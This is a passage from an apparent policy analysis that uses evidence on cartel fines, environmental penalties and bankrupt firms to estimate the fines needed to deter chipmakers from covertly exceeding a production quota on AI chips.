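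These figures imply that the average convicted cartel pays less than the harm it did. If the right penalty is the harm divided by p, and p is 22 percent, then penalties at 9 to 21 percent of that level equal 41 to 95 percent of the harm. According to a summary by the American Antitrust Institute, Connor and Lande (2019) conclude in *Does Crime Pay?* that the great majority of cartel members still profit after paying every penalty, and that penalties should be five times as high.

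Connor and Lande base their estimate on the harm to victims, which is larger than the cartel's gain because some buyers give up the product. A quota fine only has to outweigh the gain, so by that standard their estimate probably overstates a little how far fines fall short.

The average also hides large differences between cartels. *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) describes earlier work by Bolotova and Connor on fines and private damages in international cartels. The average cartel paid 18.9 percent of the sales affected, but the median was only 4.9 percent. The average overcharge, the amount by which the cartel raised its price, was 27.8 percent. Cartels with higher overcharges tended to pay smaller fines, perhaps because their members confessed in return for leniency.

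American sentencing guidelines set the base fine for price-fixing at 20 percent of affected sales, assuming that cartels gain about 10 percent. The American Antitrust Institute (2013) told the US Sentencing Commission that the 10 percent figure may have come from a single Justice Department official, and that later studies usually found significantly larger overcharges. A fixed fine per wafer could go out of date in the same way.

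### Why studies of European fines disagree

In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier examined 64 European Commission cartel decisions from 1975 to 2009 and found the fines too low whatever the chance of detection. Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013) report in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* that only one of the 64 was large enough to deter by Combe and Monnier's standard. Using a different formula, Allain and colleagues estimated that about 30 to 80 percent of 121 fines on individual companies, from decisions between 2005 and 2010, were large enough to deter, depending on the assumptions.

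Combe and Monnier multiply a cartel's yearly gain by the number of years it lasted and divide the result by the chance of detection in a single year, about 15 percent. But a cartel that lasts eight years takes that risk eight times, so its chance of getting caught at some point is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73 percent.

Allain and colleagues ask instead whether a member gains by staying in the cartel for one more year. Let π be the extra profit from that year, α the chance of detection during it and F the fine. Leaving is better when

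α × F > π, or equivalently F > π / α.

The formula excludes profits from earlier years because the member has already earned them whether it stays or leaves, so the fine needed doesn't grow with the cartel's age. At α = 15 percent, the fine is 6.67 times the yearly gain.

An average European cartel shows how much the formula matters. Haucap and colleagues report that Smuda (2014) found a mean overcharge of 20.7 percent of the selling price across 191 estimates from European markets, and that the cartels lasted 8.35 years on average. If we ignore the sales lost to higher prices, the yearly gain is 20.7 percent of sales. The table compares several standards with the fine under the EU method described earlier, before adjustments and with 16 percent for both gravity and the entry fee.

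| Standard | Amount, as a percentage of one year's sales |
|---|---|
| Fine under the EU method | 150 |
| Total gain over the cartel's life | 173 |
| Combe and Monnier's formula | 1,152 |
| Total gain divided by the chance of detection over the cartel's life | 233 |
| Allain and colleagues' formula | 138 |

This fine is less than a seventh of what it should be by Combe and Monnier's standard, but slightly larger than necessary by Allain and colleagues'. Smuda, like Combe and Monnier, concluded that fines had been too low, though most of the cartels in that study came before the EU adopted its present method of setting fines in 2006.

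Allain and colleagues rightly reject dividing a cartel's total gain by the chance of detection in a single year, because this exaggerates the fine needed. Their own formula assumes that a company that quits is safe and that one that stays will eventually be caught. It therefore suits a company deciding whether to keep cheating better than one planning to cheat for a fixed time and then stop. For a company with a fixed plan, it is more appropriate to divide the total gain by the chance of ever being caught.

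### Overcharges, leniency and delay

Even with Allain and colleagues' formula, the result depends on how much cartels raise prices. The next table gives the percentage of the 121 fines that were large enough to deter, assuming that α is 15 percent and that prices would be 10 percent above cost without the cartel. The second column assumes that buyers don't reduce their purchases when the price rises. The third assumes that they buy about 2 percent less for each 1 percent increase, which makes a cartel less profitable.

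| Overcharge, as a percentage of the competitive price | Buyers don't react | Buyers react strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 87 |
| 13 | 52 | 67 |
| 20 | 40 | 51 |
| 30 | 30 | 44 |

Allain and colleagues say that most recent fines were large enough if the overcharge is about 13 percent, or if it is 20 percent and buyers react strongly. They prefer a figure around 13 to 15 percent, from work in which Boyer and Kotchoni corrected published estimates for bias. According to Haucap and colleagues, Boyer and Kotchoni put the median at 16 percent in a later version. At that level, roughly half of the fines would be large enough if buyers didn't react. Smuda's mean of 20.7 percent of the selling price equals about 26 percent of the competitive price, which would make most of the fines too small.

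The detection rate is even less certain. Allain and colleagues take their 15 percent partly from a study of American cartels between 1961 and 1988, which put the yearly chance of detection at no more than 13 to 17 percent for cartels that authorities eventually caught. An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that no reliable estimate exists because undetected cartels are missing from the data, and treats 15 percent as an approximate upper bound. In one of Allain and colleagues' scenarios, with a 20 percent overcharge and a moderate reaction from buyers, lowering the rate from 15 to 10 percent reduces the share of sufficient fines from 44 to 33 percent.

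Allain and colleagues also mostly use the fine before leniency reductions, and many companies paid less than that. But leniency lowers the fine needed to deter a cartel. In their model, that fine drops from 6.67 to 5.67 times the yearly gain if a member that reports the cartel pays nothing.

The VoxEU article compares the fines that 63 companies finally received with their estimated extra profits, which requires no estimate of the chance of detection. Both amounts are discounted at 5 percent a year to the date when the cartel began. If the extra profit was 7.4 percent of sales, the fine was smaller than the profit for 27 of the companies, or 43 percent. If it was 18.1 percent of sales, the fine was smaller for 81 percent. For those companies, the cartel would have been profitable even if detection had been certain.

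Fines deter less partly because they come late. EU cartel investigations took four to six years, and a company could expect to pay 10 to 20 years after deciding to join a cartel. The article estimates that halving the investigation time would increase the value of the expected fine by 10 percent. For the $15 billion covert run with a 25 percent chance of being fined, a five-year delay at 5 percent interest raises the fine needed to deter it from $60 billion to about $77 billion. A quota law could remove the benefit of delay by charging interest from the date of the violation.

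### Whether higher fines changed behaviour

Haucap and colleagues studied how cartels responded when fines rose. Using a database of 1,304 cartels from 1990 to 2017, they compared EU cases with cases elsewhere, before and after the EU adopted its 2006 fining guidelines. Relative to other jurisdictions, penalties in the EU rose by about 6 percentage points as a share of sales, and overcharges fell by about 21 points.

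After the 2006 reform, cartel overcharges fell by about 10 points in the EU and rose by about 11 points elsewhere. This is some evidence that companies respond to fines even when the fines fall short of the ideal level, but about half of the difference comes from the rise outside the EU. Only 210 cartels had enough information for the estimate. The comparison also counts a cartel as "after" the reform if it ended in 2006 or later, although it may have set its prices years before.

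The database also contains only discovered cartels. If higher fines led the most harmful cartels to hide better, average overcharges among discovered cartels could fall without any improvement in the market. Fines could also reduce overcharges without preventing cartels. Similarly, fines for breaking a quota might lead companies to make fewer hidden chips without stopping them from cheating.

### What the cartel studies imply for a covert run

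Allain and colleagues' formula would apply fairly well to a fab that exceeded its quota year after year. If the fab earned $3 billion a year from hidden chips and had a 15 percent chance of being detected each year, a $20 billion fine would be enough to make its owner stop. That is only slightly above the $18.7 billion at which a 10 percent turnover rule would currently cap TSMC's fine. Under Combe and Monnier's formula, the fine after six years would have to be $120 billion, more than all of TSMC's cash and securities.

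The formula applies even without a second company that might defect, because a single manufacturer can also compare another year's gain with the risk. But it assumes that a company is safe once it quits, which is less realistic. Hidden chips can stay in use for years, and inspectors might trace them to the fab long after production stopped. A manufacturer that already faced this risk would gain less by stopping. The lasting evidence would also raise its overall chance of punishment, which should make it less willing to start.

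Dividing one year's gain by the yearly detection rate has no particular advantage for a run that takes twelve days. The manufacturer earns the whole $15 billion at once, so the fine needed is still G / p, where p is the chance of punishment at any later time.

Fines designed for cartels would also be too small for a covert run, because cartels gain much less on each dollar of sales. A cartel that raises its price by 16 percent without losing customers gains about 14 cents per dollar. In the chip example, the violator gains 75 cents, since a $40,000 accelerator costs $10,000 to make. At a yearly detection rate of 15 percent, deterring a continuing violator would take a fine of five times its yearly covert sales. With the percentages used above, the EU method would produce a fine of only about a third of those sales for a one-year violation, unless the authority also counted sales of legal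 chips.

Customers overcharged by a cartel can also sue for damages, which Connor and Lande count as part of the penalty. Buyers of hidden chips would have no such claim, because extra supply lowers prices. The government's fine would therefore have to make up more of the total penalty under a quota than under competition law.

The cartel dispute would be easier to settle if authorities investigated a random sample of industries as thoroughly as they investigate suspects. The share of cartels in that sample that authorities had previously missed would give a much better estimate of p. A quota authority could run a simpler test by arranging for a few fabs to hide a known number of wafers, without warning the inspectors, and recording how often the inspectors found the discrepancy. This would measure the chance of discovery but not the later chance of proof and punishment.

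### Memory chips, screens and processors

Authorities have already fined several large makers of chips and electronic components, though for manipulating markets and not for making too much.

From 1999 to 2002, makers of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, agreed on the prices they charged a few large computer companies. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 and paid a $300 million fine. The fine was well under 1 percent of its yearly turnover and equalled about eleven days of its 2004 profit. Hynix agreed to pay $185 million over five years, Infineon paid $160 million and Elpida paid $84 million. Micron, the only large American producer, reported the cartel and received leniency. Several managers at Samsung and Hynix went to prison.

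The companies agreed to these amounts, so no jury had to measure their gain. Prosecutors put American DRAM sales at about $7.7 billion in 2004. If the cartel had raised prices by 10 percent on sales of that size, it would have gained about $700 million a year. The corporate fines totaled about $730 million, which would be too small to offset the gain from a three-year conspiracy. But the cartel affected only sales to certain customers, so the gain could have been far lower.

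American authorities reduced Hynix's fine because they feared for its solvency, but they probably overestimated the risk. The company had lost huge sums during the memory slump, and its creditors had taken control. Yet it had already made a profit of about 1.7 trillion won, or roughly $1.5 billion, in 2004. The fine was about an eighth of that profit and 3 to 4 percent of its sales. Letting Hynix pay the full fine in instalments might have been enough to protect it.

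AU Optronics is the best case for comparing a fine with a proven gain. The Taiwanese company makes liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels, using some of the same methods as chipmakers. It went to trial instead of pleading guilty, and in 2012 a jury in San Francisco convicted it of fixing prices and found that the cartel as a whole had gained at least $500 million. That finding allowed a fine of up to twice the gain, or $1 billion.

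Prosecutors asked the court to fine AU Optronics the full $1 billion. They calculated the company's affected sales at $2.34 billion, which gave a range of $936 million to $1.87 billion under the sentencing guidelines. Judge Susan Illston imposed $500 million, about 4 percent of the company's 2011 turnover. Federal law requires sentences to be no greater than necessary, and AU Optronics had also lost about $2 billion in 2011. The judge placed the company on probation under an independent monitor and sentenced two executives to three years in prison.

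The fine was probably larger than AU Optronics's own gain. If the cartel raised prices by 16 percent, the company's share of the gain was about $320 million. A $500 million fine would deter the company only if p, the chance of being caught and fined, were above about 65 percent. For the $1 billion fine that prosecutors wanted, p would have had to be about 32 percent. Both are higher than the 20 to 24 percent that Connor and Lande take from the literature, so even the larger fine would not have deterred the company by itself.

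A jury found that the LCD cartel gained at least $500 million. If the chance of being penalized is 22 percent, deterring a gain of that size takes about $2.3 billion in penalties. Criminal fines on all the companies came to about $1.4 billion, and settlements with buyers added about $1.5 billion. The total of about $2.9 billion was therefore large enough if the cartel gained only the minimum. The fines alone would have been too small, and a quota violator wouldn't face claims from buyers.

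In 2014 an appeals court upheld the fine and confirmed that prosecutors could base it on the gain of the entire cartel.

Intel's European case shows how much appeals can reduce a fine. In 2009 the European Commission fined the company €1.06 billion, or 4.15 percent of its 2008 turnover. It accused Intel of giving computer makers rebates for buying nearly all their processors from Intel, and of paying them to delay or cancel products containing chips from its rival AMD. The main steps since then were as follows.

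- In 2014 the EU's General Court upheld the whole fine.
- In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined Intel's economic arguments.
- In 2022 the General Court rejected the Commission's analysis of the rebates. It annulled the entire fine because it couldn't tell how much of it related to the other payments.
- In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for those payments alone.
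- In December 2025 the General Court reduced this to about €237 million, partly because the payments had affected relatively few computers.

The final fine is just under 1 percent of Intel's 2008 turnover, for conduct that ended in 2006. After the annulment, Intel also claimed about €593 million in interest on the money it had paid. Courts made the reductions because they found weaknesses in the evidence and the method, not because a government wanted to protect Intel, so the reductions bear more on p, the chance that a violation leads to punishment, than on the political ceiling. A quota case should be easier to prove, since inspectors would have to count wafers rather than show that a rebate harmed competition.

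The next table summarises the fines. Turnover figures are for the last full year before each fine, except in the final row, which uses Intel's 2008 turnover for comparison.

| Company and case | Fine | Share of yearly turnover | What is known about the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, DRAM, 2005 | $300 million | under 1 percent | no proven figure |
| Hynix, DRAM, 2005 | $185 million | 3 to 4 percent | no proven figure |
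| AU Optronics, LCD, 2012 | $500 million | about 4 percent | at least $500 million for the whole cartel |
| Intel, processors, 2009 | €1.06 billion | 4.15 percent | no proven figure |
| Intel, after the 2025 ruling | €237 million | just under 1 percent | no proven figure |

None of these fines came near 10 percent of turnover. The largest was about a fiftieth of the $60 billion needed to deter the example run at p = 0.25, even without adjusting for inflation.

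### Whether governments punish a chipmaker they need

The DRAM and LCD cases show that the United States will fine foreign component makers and imprison their managers. They are weak evidence of how large a fine is politically possible, because the fines were too small to interrupt production and most of the companies had competitors that could supply the same customers.

In 2015 China fined Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, about $975 million, or 8 percent of its 2013 sales in the country, for abusing its dominant position in patents and chips. Chinese phone makers depended heavily on Qualcomm, but the settlement also lowered the royalties they paid, so punishing the company helped domestic industry.

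Taiwan's competition authority fined Qualcomm NT$23.4 billion, then about $774 million, in 2017. The economics ministry worried about the effect on cooperation with Qualcomm, an important customer for Taiwanese foundries. In 2018 the authority settled for the NT$2.73 billion Qualcomm had already paid, less than an eighth of the original fine. Qualcomm promised to invest $700 million in Taiwan over five years.

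Taiwan's settlement with Qualcomm is probably the clearest sign that politics limits fines in the chip industry, although legal doubts about the case may also have encouraged it. Taiwan had far less reason to protect Qualcomm than it would have to protect TSMC. A fine for breaking a quota would also have less political appeal than China's fine on Qualcomm, because it would punish a domestic company for making chips that customers wanted.

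In South Korea, a court sent Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, to prison for bribery in January 2021. The government paroled him that August, and the presidential office spoke of public hopes that he would help with semiconductors and vaccines. The government pardoned him a year later, citing the need to overcome an economic crisis. Even a prison sentence may be cut short if a country's leaders think its largest chipmaker needs the executive who is serving it.

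Economic conditions can also reduce fines, even when regulators show chipmakers no special favour. According to VoxEU, the European Commission's increases for aggravating factors averaged 40 to 60 percent of the basic fine before 2008, then fell to 15 to 20 percent during the financial crisis. In 2010, 45 percent of the companies the Commission fined asked for a reduction because they couldn't pay, and just under a third of those requests succeeded. Regulators might be similarly cautious if they discovered a violation during a collapse in chip demand.

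Export-control penalties have generally been modest too. The foundry GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 in 2024 for shipping $17 million of wafers without a licence, and the design-software company Cadence agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

The American inquiries into Nvidia and Megaspeed are a current test of political will, but their outcome is unknown. In 2024 the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the department stopped its work after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Most of that account comes from unnamed officials, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*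 (Public Trust Tracker, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted properly. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but had announced no charges by 1 December. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, President Trump publicly urged the company to take him back, according to *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia has since reinstated him. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). So far nobody has established that Nvidia broke the law or that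 political pressure changed the investigation.

If prosecutors eventually prove a violation by an important chip company, the most useful evidence of whether politics limits fines will be the penalty they request and the reasons for any reduction. A small penalty would be strong evidence of such a limit if the proven offence was serious and the company's importance was the stated reason, but it would show little if the offence was minor. The strongest evidence against a limit would be a government collecting a fine of many billions of dollars from its own leading chipmaker while customers had no other supplier.

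## How firms behave when they cannot be made to pay in full

Governments may be lenient with a chipmaker they need, but a fine can also fail because the company can't afford it. In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm, a company takes too little care when its possible liability exceeds its assets. Economists have tested this prediction mainly on polluters and oil producers, comparing their behaviour before and after a change in how much they could lose.

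### Passing dangerous work to small firms

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins published one of the first large tests in 1990. They studied hazards that harm people many years later, such as workers' exposure to carcinogens, and compared the growth in the number of small firms across American industries. They estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Pommey cites their finding that when an input is risky to make, large firms prefer to buy it from small firms with few assets, so that injured workers can't collect damages from the large firm.

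The number of firms is only indirect evidence. Hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, and a count doesn't measure how careful those firms were.

American oil and gas companies must plug, or seal, a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that wells with low revenue are transferred especially often and tend to go to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells later produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The sellers include large, profitable companies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

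This is some of the best evidence that the judgment-proof problem can involve very large companies. A rich company can avoid a liability by selling it to a company too poor to pay. But an old well is worth little and carries a large liability, whereas an advanced fab is the most valuable thing a chipmaker owns. TSMC would be unlikely to sell one to a nearly bankrupt operator just to avoid a fine. It could more easily sell covertly made wafers to a reseller with few assets.

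### A ruling that protected parent companies

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies what happened when American parent companies became less responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, companies can owe the cost of cleaning up toxic sites even after a plant has closed. Federal appeals courts at first disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected those tests in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent now pays only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud.

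The ruling changed little in regions where courts already used a narrow test, so plants there served as the comparison group. The sample covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants, relative to the comparison group. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent. Releases didn't change at plants with no parent company, which makes a regional cause such as the local economy less likely.

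The plants made fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, but they didn't produce measurably more goods or employ more people. Akey and Appel also found that investors valued the protection. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares of the parent companies with the most affected plants rose by roughly 1 percent relative to those of other parent companies, although the decision itself had no detectable effect on share prices.

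The larger response among public companies does not necessarily carry over to chipmakers, because the increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. It was also concentrated among companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Akey and Appel warn that the plants in these subgroups differed in other ways too, so financial weakness may not be the whole explanation.

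Under *Bestfoods*, a parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and monitor its performance without becoming liable. A parent that ordered a covert run and directed the fab's staff would probably still be liable, but one that set impossible profit targets and asked no questions might not be. A quota law could close this gap by making a parent pay whenever it had the power to control the fab, as some appeals courts did before 1998.

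### Texas oil producers that had to post a bond

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to back their environmental obligations with a bond or similar security. Before that, a small producer could abandon its wells, go out of business and leave the state to pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study how producers responded. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when they became subject to the rule.

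Many small producers left the industry. The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the percentage of firms in each size group that left in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect. Revenue is in 2010 dollars, and the ranges are approximate.

| Size group | Yearly revenue | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | under $27,000 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
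| Second fifth | $27,000 to $86,000 | 9.9 | 22.1 |
| Third fifth | $86,000 to $251,000 | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000 to $1 million | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Largest fifth | over $1 million | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Firms that left after the rule took effect also abandoned fewer wells, about 3 a month in total compared with 16 before. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter per lease, and by a third among the smallest 80 percent of firms. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. The fall was 51 percent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, so part of the improvement may have had other causes. Large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

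The loss of production was modest. Output from the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over many of their leases. Bonds are therefore quite good at removing firms that were profitable only because they could leave their bills to others.

The study counts the top fifth of producers by revenue as "large", including some with just over $1 million a year. The biggest producer in the sample, with about $2.3 billion, had less than a fifth of SMIC's present revenue. The study therefore compares very small firms with a mixture of modest and large ones, and provides almost no evidence about companies the size of TSMC.

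Later events in Texas were less encouraging. The bond depends on the number of wells, but an operator with 100 or more can post a total of $250,000. That is at most $2,500 per well, an eighth of the lowest typical plugging cost. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year during the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. Trey Cowan, an energy analyst, finds that taxpayers pay a growing share of the cleanup. A bond for a chip quota would have the same weakness if it had a low fixed maximum.

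### Cleanup duties that survived bankruptcy

Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied about 350 companies that went bankrupt while subject to American water-pollution limits. According to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, their rate of excess pollution was 50 percent higher as bankruptcy approached, and serious violations rose by 80 percent. Once they filed, pollution returned to its earlier level and usually stayed there.

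Ohlrogge's explanation is that bankruptcy shifts control of the company from shareholders, who have almost nothing at stake, towards creditors, who still have a lot of money to lose and don't want new environmental costs. Some factories also get new owners who can afford better equipment.

This pattern suggests that the most dangerous time for a quota may be the year or two before a chipmaker fails, when inspectors don't yet know how weak it is. A secret production run would also tempt such a company more than skipping pollution controls does, because it could bring in enough cash to save the business.

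In another study, Ohlrogge examined a 2009 appeals court ruling that the Apex Oil Company still had to clean up old contamination after reorganising in bankruptcy. Creditors could therefore no longer expect bankruptcy to erase such duties and leave more money for them. The ruling applied in three Midwestern states, and Ohlrogge looked at companies that operated only there. They cut their on-site releases of toxic chemicals by 12 to 30 percent, mostly through better disposal. Many of their lenders also added stricter conditions on toxic waste to loans.

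*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines how the same ruling affected American public companies. Among companies that released the chemicals concerned and were close to bankruptcy, pollution fell and borrowing became more expensive. This supports the view that lenders enforced the change, because a bank has much less reason to ask about a company's waste when the company is financially healthy and the bank expects full repayment.

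A quota law could copy the Apex rule by making fines survive a reorganisation. A bank that lent money to a struggling chipmaker would then want to see its wafer counts to check that it was keeping to the quota. The rule would add little deterrence for TSMC, because its lenders have no reason to worry about a fine it can easily pay.

### Rich companies that broke the law profitably

Large companies also break environmental laws when they could easily pay the fine. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson examined 845 civil Clean Air Act cases against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy is that a fine should at least remove what a company gained by breaking the law. Atkinson recreated the agency's method for calculating this gain, which comes mainly from delaying the purchase of expensive equipment and using the money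 elsewhere in the meantime.

In 36 percent of the cases, the company still profited after paying the penalty. The database did not record when each violation began and ended, so Atkinson's calculation covers only the time between the EPA's referral of a case to the Justice Department and the court complaint. The share would have been higher if the calculation had covered the full length of each violation.

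Large violations were the most profitable. In the quarter of cases where obeying the law would have cost more than $10 million, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty. In the top tenth, where it would have cost more than $67 million, the median was 7.9 times. Across all 845 cases, penalties totaled $961 million and gains totaled $4.15 billion.

The mining company Asarco is a typical example. In 2015 it agreed to install equipment costing an estimated $150 million at a copper smelter in Arizona. Assuming Atkinson's conservative dates for the delay, Asarco had gained about $32.6 million by waiting, and it paid $13.5 million for penalties and local projects. But the smelter had been breaking the rules since 2005, the equipment ended up costing $229 million, and Asarco didn't finish the work until 2019. Using those dates and that cost, the gain may have been as high as $185 million.

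In every case where the violation was profitable, the EPA had legal authority to impose a larger penalty, so neither the legal limit nor the company's ability to pay explains the low fines. Atkinson thinks the most likely reasons are limited staff and a wish to stop the pollution quickly. A company is more likely to fight a large penalty in court, and the plant may keep polluting while it does. Atkinson estimates that ending one profitable violation was worth between $67 million and $346 million a year to society, so a quick settlement with a small fine could look sensible to the officials handling the case.

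Officials have less reason to settle for a small fine when a chip run is covert, because it may be over before they discover it. But they might still accept one in return for the location of the hidden chips, or to avoid years of litigation against a company with better-paid lawyers. A law could limit this discretion by setting a minimum fine per wafer.

Atkinson's estimates also cover only companies that the EPA caught. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large public companies are ever detected. If the same were true of air pollution, penalties would have to be about thirteen times as large, rather than 4.3 times, to make violations unprofitable on average. Detecting fraud is quite different from detecting smokestack emissions, so this calculation only illustrates how much undetected violations could matter.

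DuPont, a rich chemical company, polluted the area around a plant in West Virginia with a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from court cases to rule out ignorance and bad governance as explanations. They concluded that polluting was a rational decision when DuPont made it. According to Atkinson's account of their work, DuPont could expect to profit from polluting if it thought its chance of getting caught was below 19 percent.

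That threshold means the cost of getting caught was a little over five times the gain. DuPont could afford to pay it, but a penalty that large deters only a company that thinks it is fairly likely to be caught.

### Tradable permits and bankrupt companies

Pollution permits work much like a quota. A company must hand in one permit for each unit it emits, and it can buy permits from other companies if it has too few. John Stranlund and Wei Zhang modelled what happens when some of these companies might go bankrupt. Bankruptcy risk can distort how the market divides emissions between companies, and it makes the initial distribution of permits matter more.

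A simple version of the incentive goes like this. Let w be the price of a permit, f the fine for a missing one, p the chance of being fined, and s the chance that the company is still solvent when the fine arrives. If its shareholders can keep the money they save, they prefer to buy the permit only when

s × p × f > w.

Suppose a permit costs $30, the fine for producing without one is $100, and the chance of being caught, p, is one half. A company that is sure to stay solvent expects to lose $50 by cheating, so it buys the permit. If the company has an even chance of going bankrupt before it can be made to pay, it expects to lose only $25 and cheats instead.

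If the profits from a covert chip run have already gone to shareholders, the fine needed to deter it likewise rises from G / p to G / (p × s), where s is the chance that the company survives until the fine arrives. With p = 0.25 and s = 0.6, the fine needed to deter the $15 billion run rises from $60 billion to $100 billion. A company that close to failure could pay neither amount. If quota rights were tradable, it might also sell its rights for cash and then produce without them.

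Philadelphia Energy Solutions, which ran the largest oil refinery on the American East Coast, escaped most of a similar duty in bankruptcy. American refiners must hand in credits for renewable fuel in proportion to the petrol and diesel they produce. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2018 and blamed the cost of the credits. It owed about 467 million of them, worth roughly $350 million. In a settlement that spring, it handed in 138 million, and the government gave up its claim to the other 329 million, or about 70 percent, worth nearly $250 million at the same price per credit. Reuters reported that the company's investors had earlier taken out at least $594 million.

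The case shows how a regulator can become just another creditor of a failing company. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the refiner reported its shortfall openly and its troubles had several causes.

British Steel escaped a fine of about £500 million in 2019. Under the EU's emissions trading system, it had to hand in allowances for its 2018 carbon emissions by the end of April, or pay the fine and still owe the allowances. Like many companies, it planned to use the free allowances it expected for the new year, but the European Commission had suspended those for British companies because of Brexit. Buying replacements would have cost about £120 million, which the company didn't have.

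The UK government provided the £120 million in return for the free 2019 allowances that British Steel would receive once Brussels released them. The company met its obligation and never paid the £500 million, but it still went into insolvency about three weeks later.

The deterrent should have been very strong, because the fine was about four times the cost of obeying and independent verification of emissions made detection almost certain. But the government wasn't willing to let a company with thousands of workers bear the fine. It treated the problem as a cash shortage caused by Brexit, and would have had less sympathy for deliberate cheating. Even so, the managers of a struggling chipmaker could reasonably expect similar help, particularly if the government already owned part of the company.

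### The headline penalty and the cash

In October 2020, the US Justice Department announced an $8.3 billion settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, over how it had marketed its drugs. The total included a criminal fine of $3.54 billion, a criminal forfeiture of $2 billion and a civil settlement of $2.8 billion. Purdue was already in bankruptcy, and it agreed to pay the department only $225 million directly, less than 3 percent of the total.

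The department was willing to credit all but $225 million of the forfeiture against money that Purdue would give to states and local governments dealing with the opioid crisis. The fine and the civil settlement became claims in the bankruptcy, alongside much larger claims from other creditors. Purdue's owners lost more than the $225 million because they were giving up the whole company, but the other $8 billion in penalties cost them almost nothing extra.

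The owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken more than $10 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2017, about half of which went to taxes. They paid the Justice Department another $225 million in a separate civil settlement. Recovering more took years of litigation. In November 2025 a judge approved a bankruptcy plan that requires the family to pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over fifteen years. A quota law would make such recovery faster if it let the authorities pursue owners for money they had taken out of a company.

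Bankruptcy has also reduced what the government collects on environmental claims. Akey and Appel list federal cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered a fraction of each claim.

For deterrence, F should therefore be the amount that the owners expect to lose, not the figure in the press release.

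### Which chipmakers these companies resemble

Most of this evidence concerns small or failing firms, and for them it is fairly strong, because studies with different methods found that they behaved worse when they had less to lose. There is only weak evidence that inability to pay changes how rich companies behave. The Clean Air Act cases and DuPont suggest that rich companies break the law because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

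TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia are rich enough to pay $60 billion, so bankruptcy rules and bonds would probably change their behaviour much less than a higher legal cap on fines or better inspection would.

The reseller with $100 million in the earlier example most resembles the small Texas producers. The Texas results are a good argument for requiring every trader in advanced AI chips to post a bond. Some small traders would leave the market, but larger ones could take over their business.

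Intel is harder to place. Its losses earlier in 2026 make it resemble the weak parent companies in Akey and Appel's study more than TSMC does. But Intel is also far larger than most of those companies, and the US government agreed in 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in it, so Intel might expect a rescue like British Steel's. The government would also bear about a tenth of any fine on Intel through its shares.

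SMIC was profitable in its latest quarter, so it isn't a failing firm. It resembles the judgment-proof companies only because the fine needed to deter a large run is more than SMIC owns. Shavell's theory therefore fits it better than the studies of firms near bankruptcy do. SMIC's state-backed shareholders might put in new money after a fine, which would help the authorities collect the fine but weaken its effect on the managers.

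### What data would settle the matter

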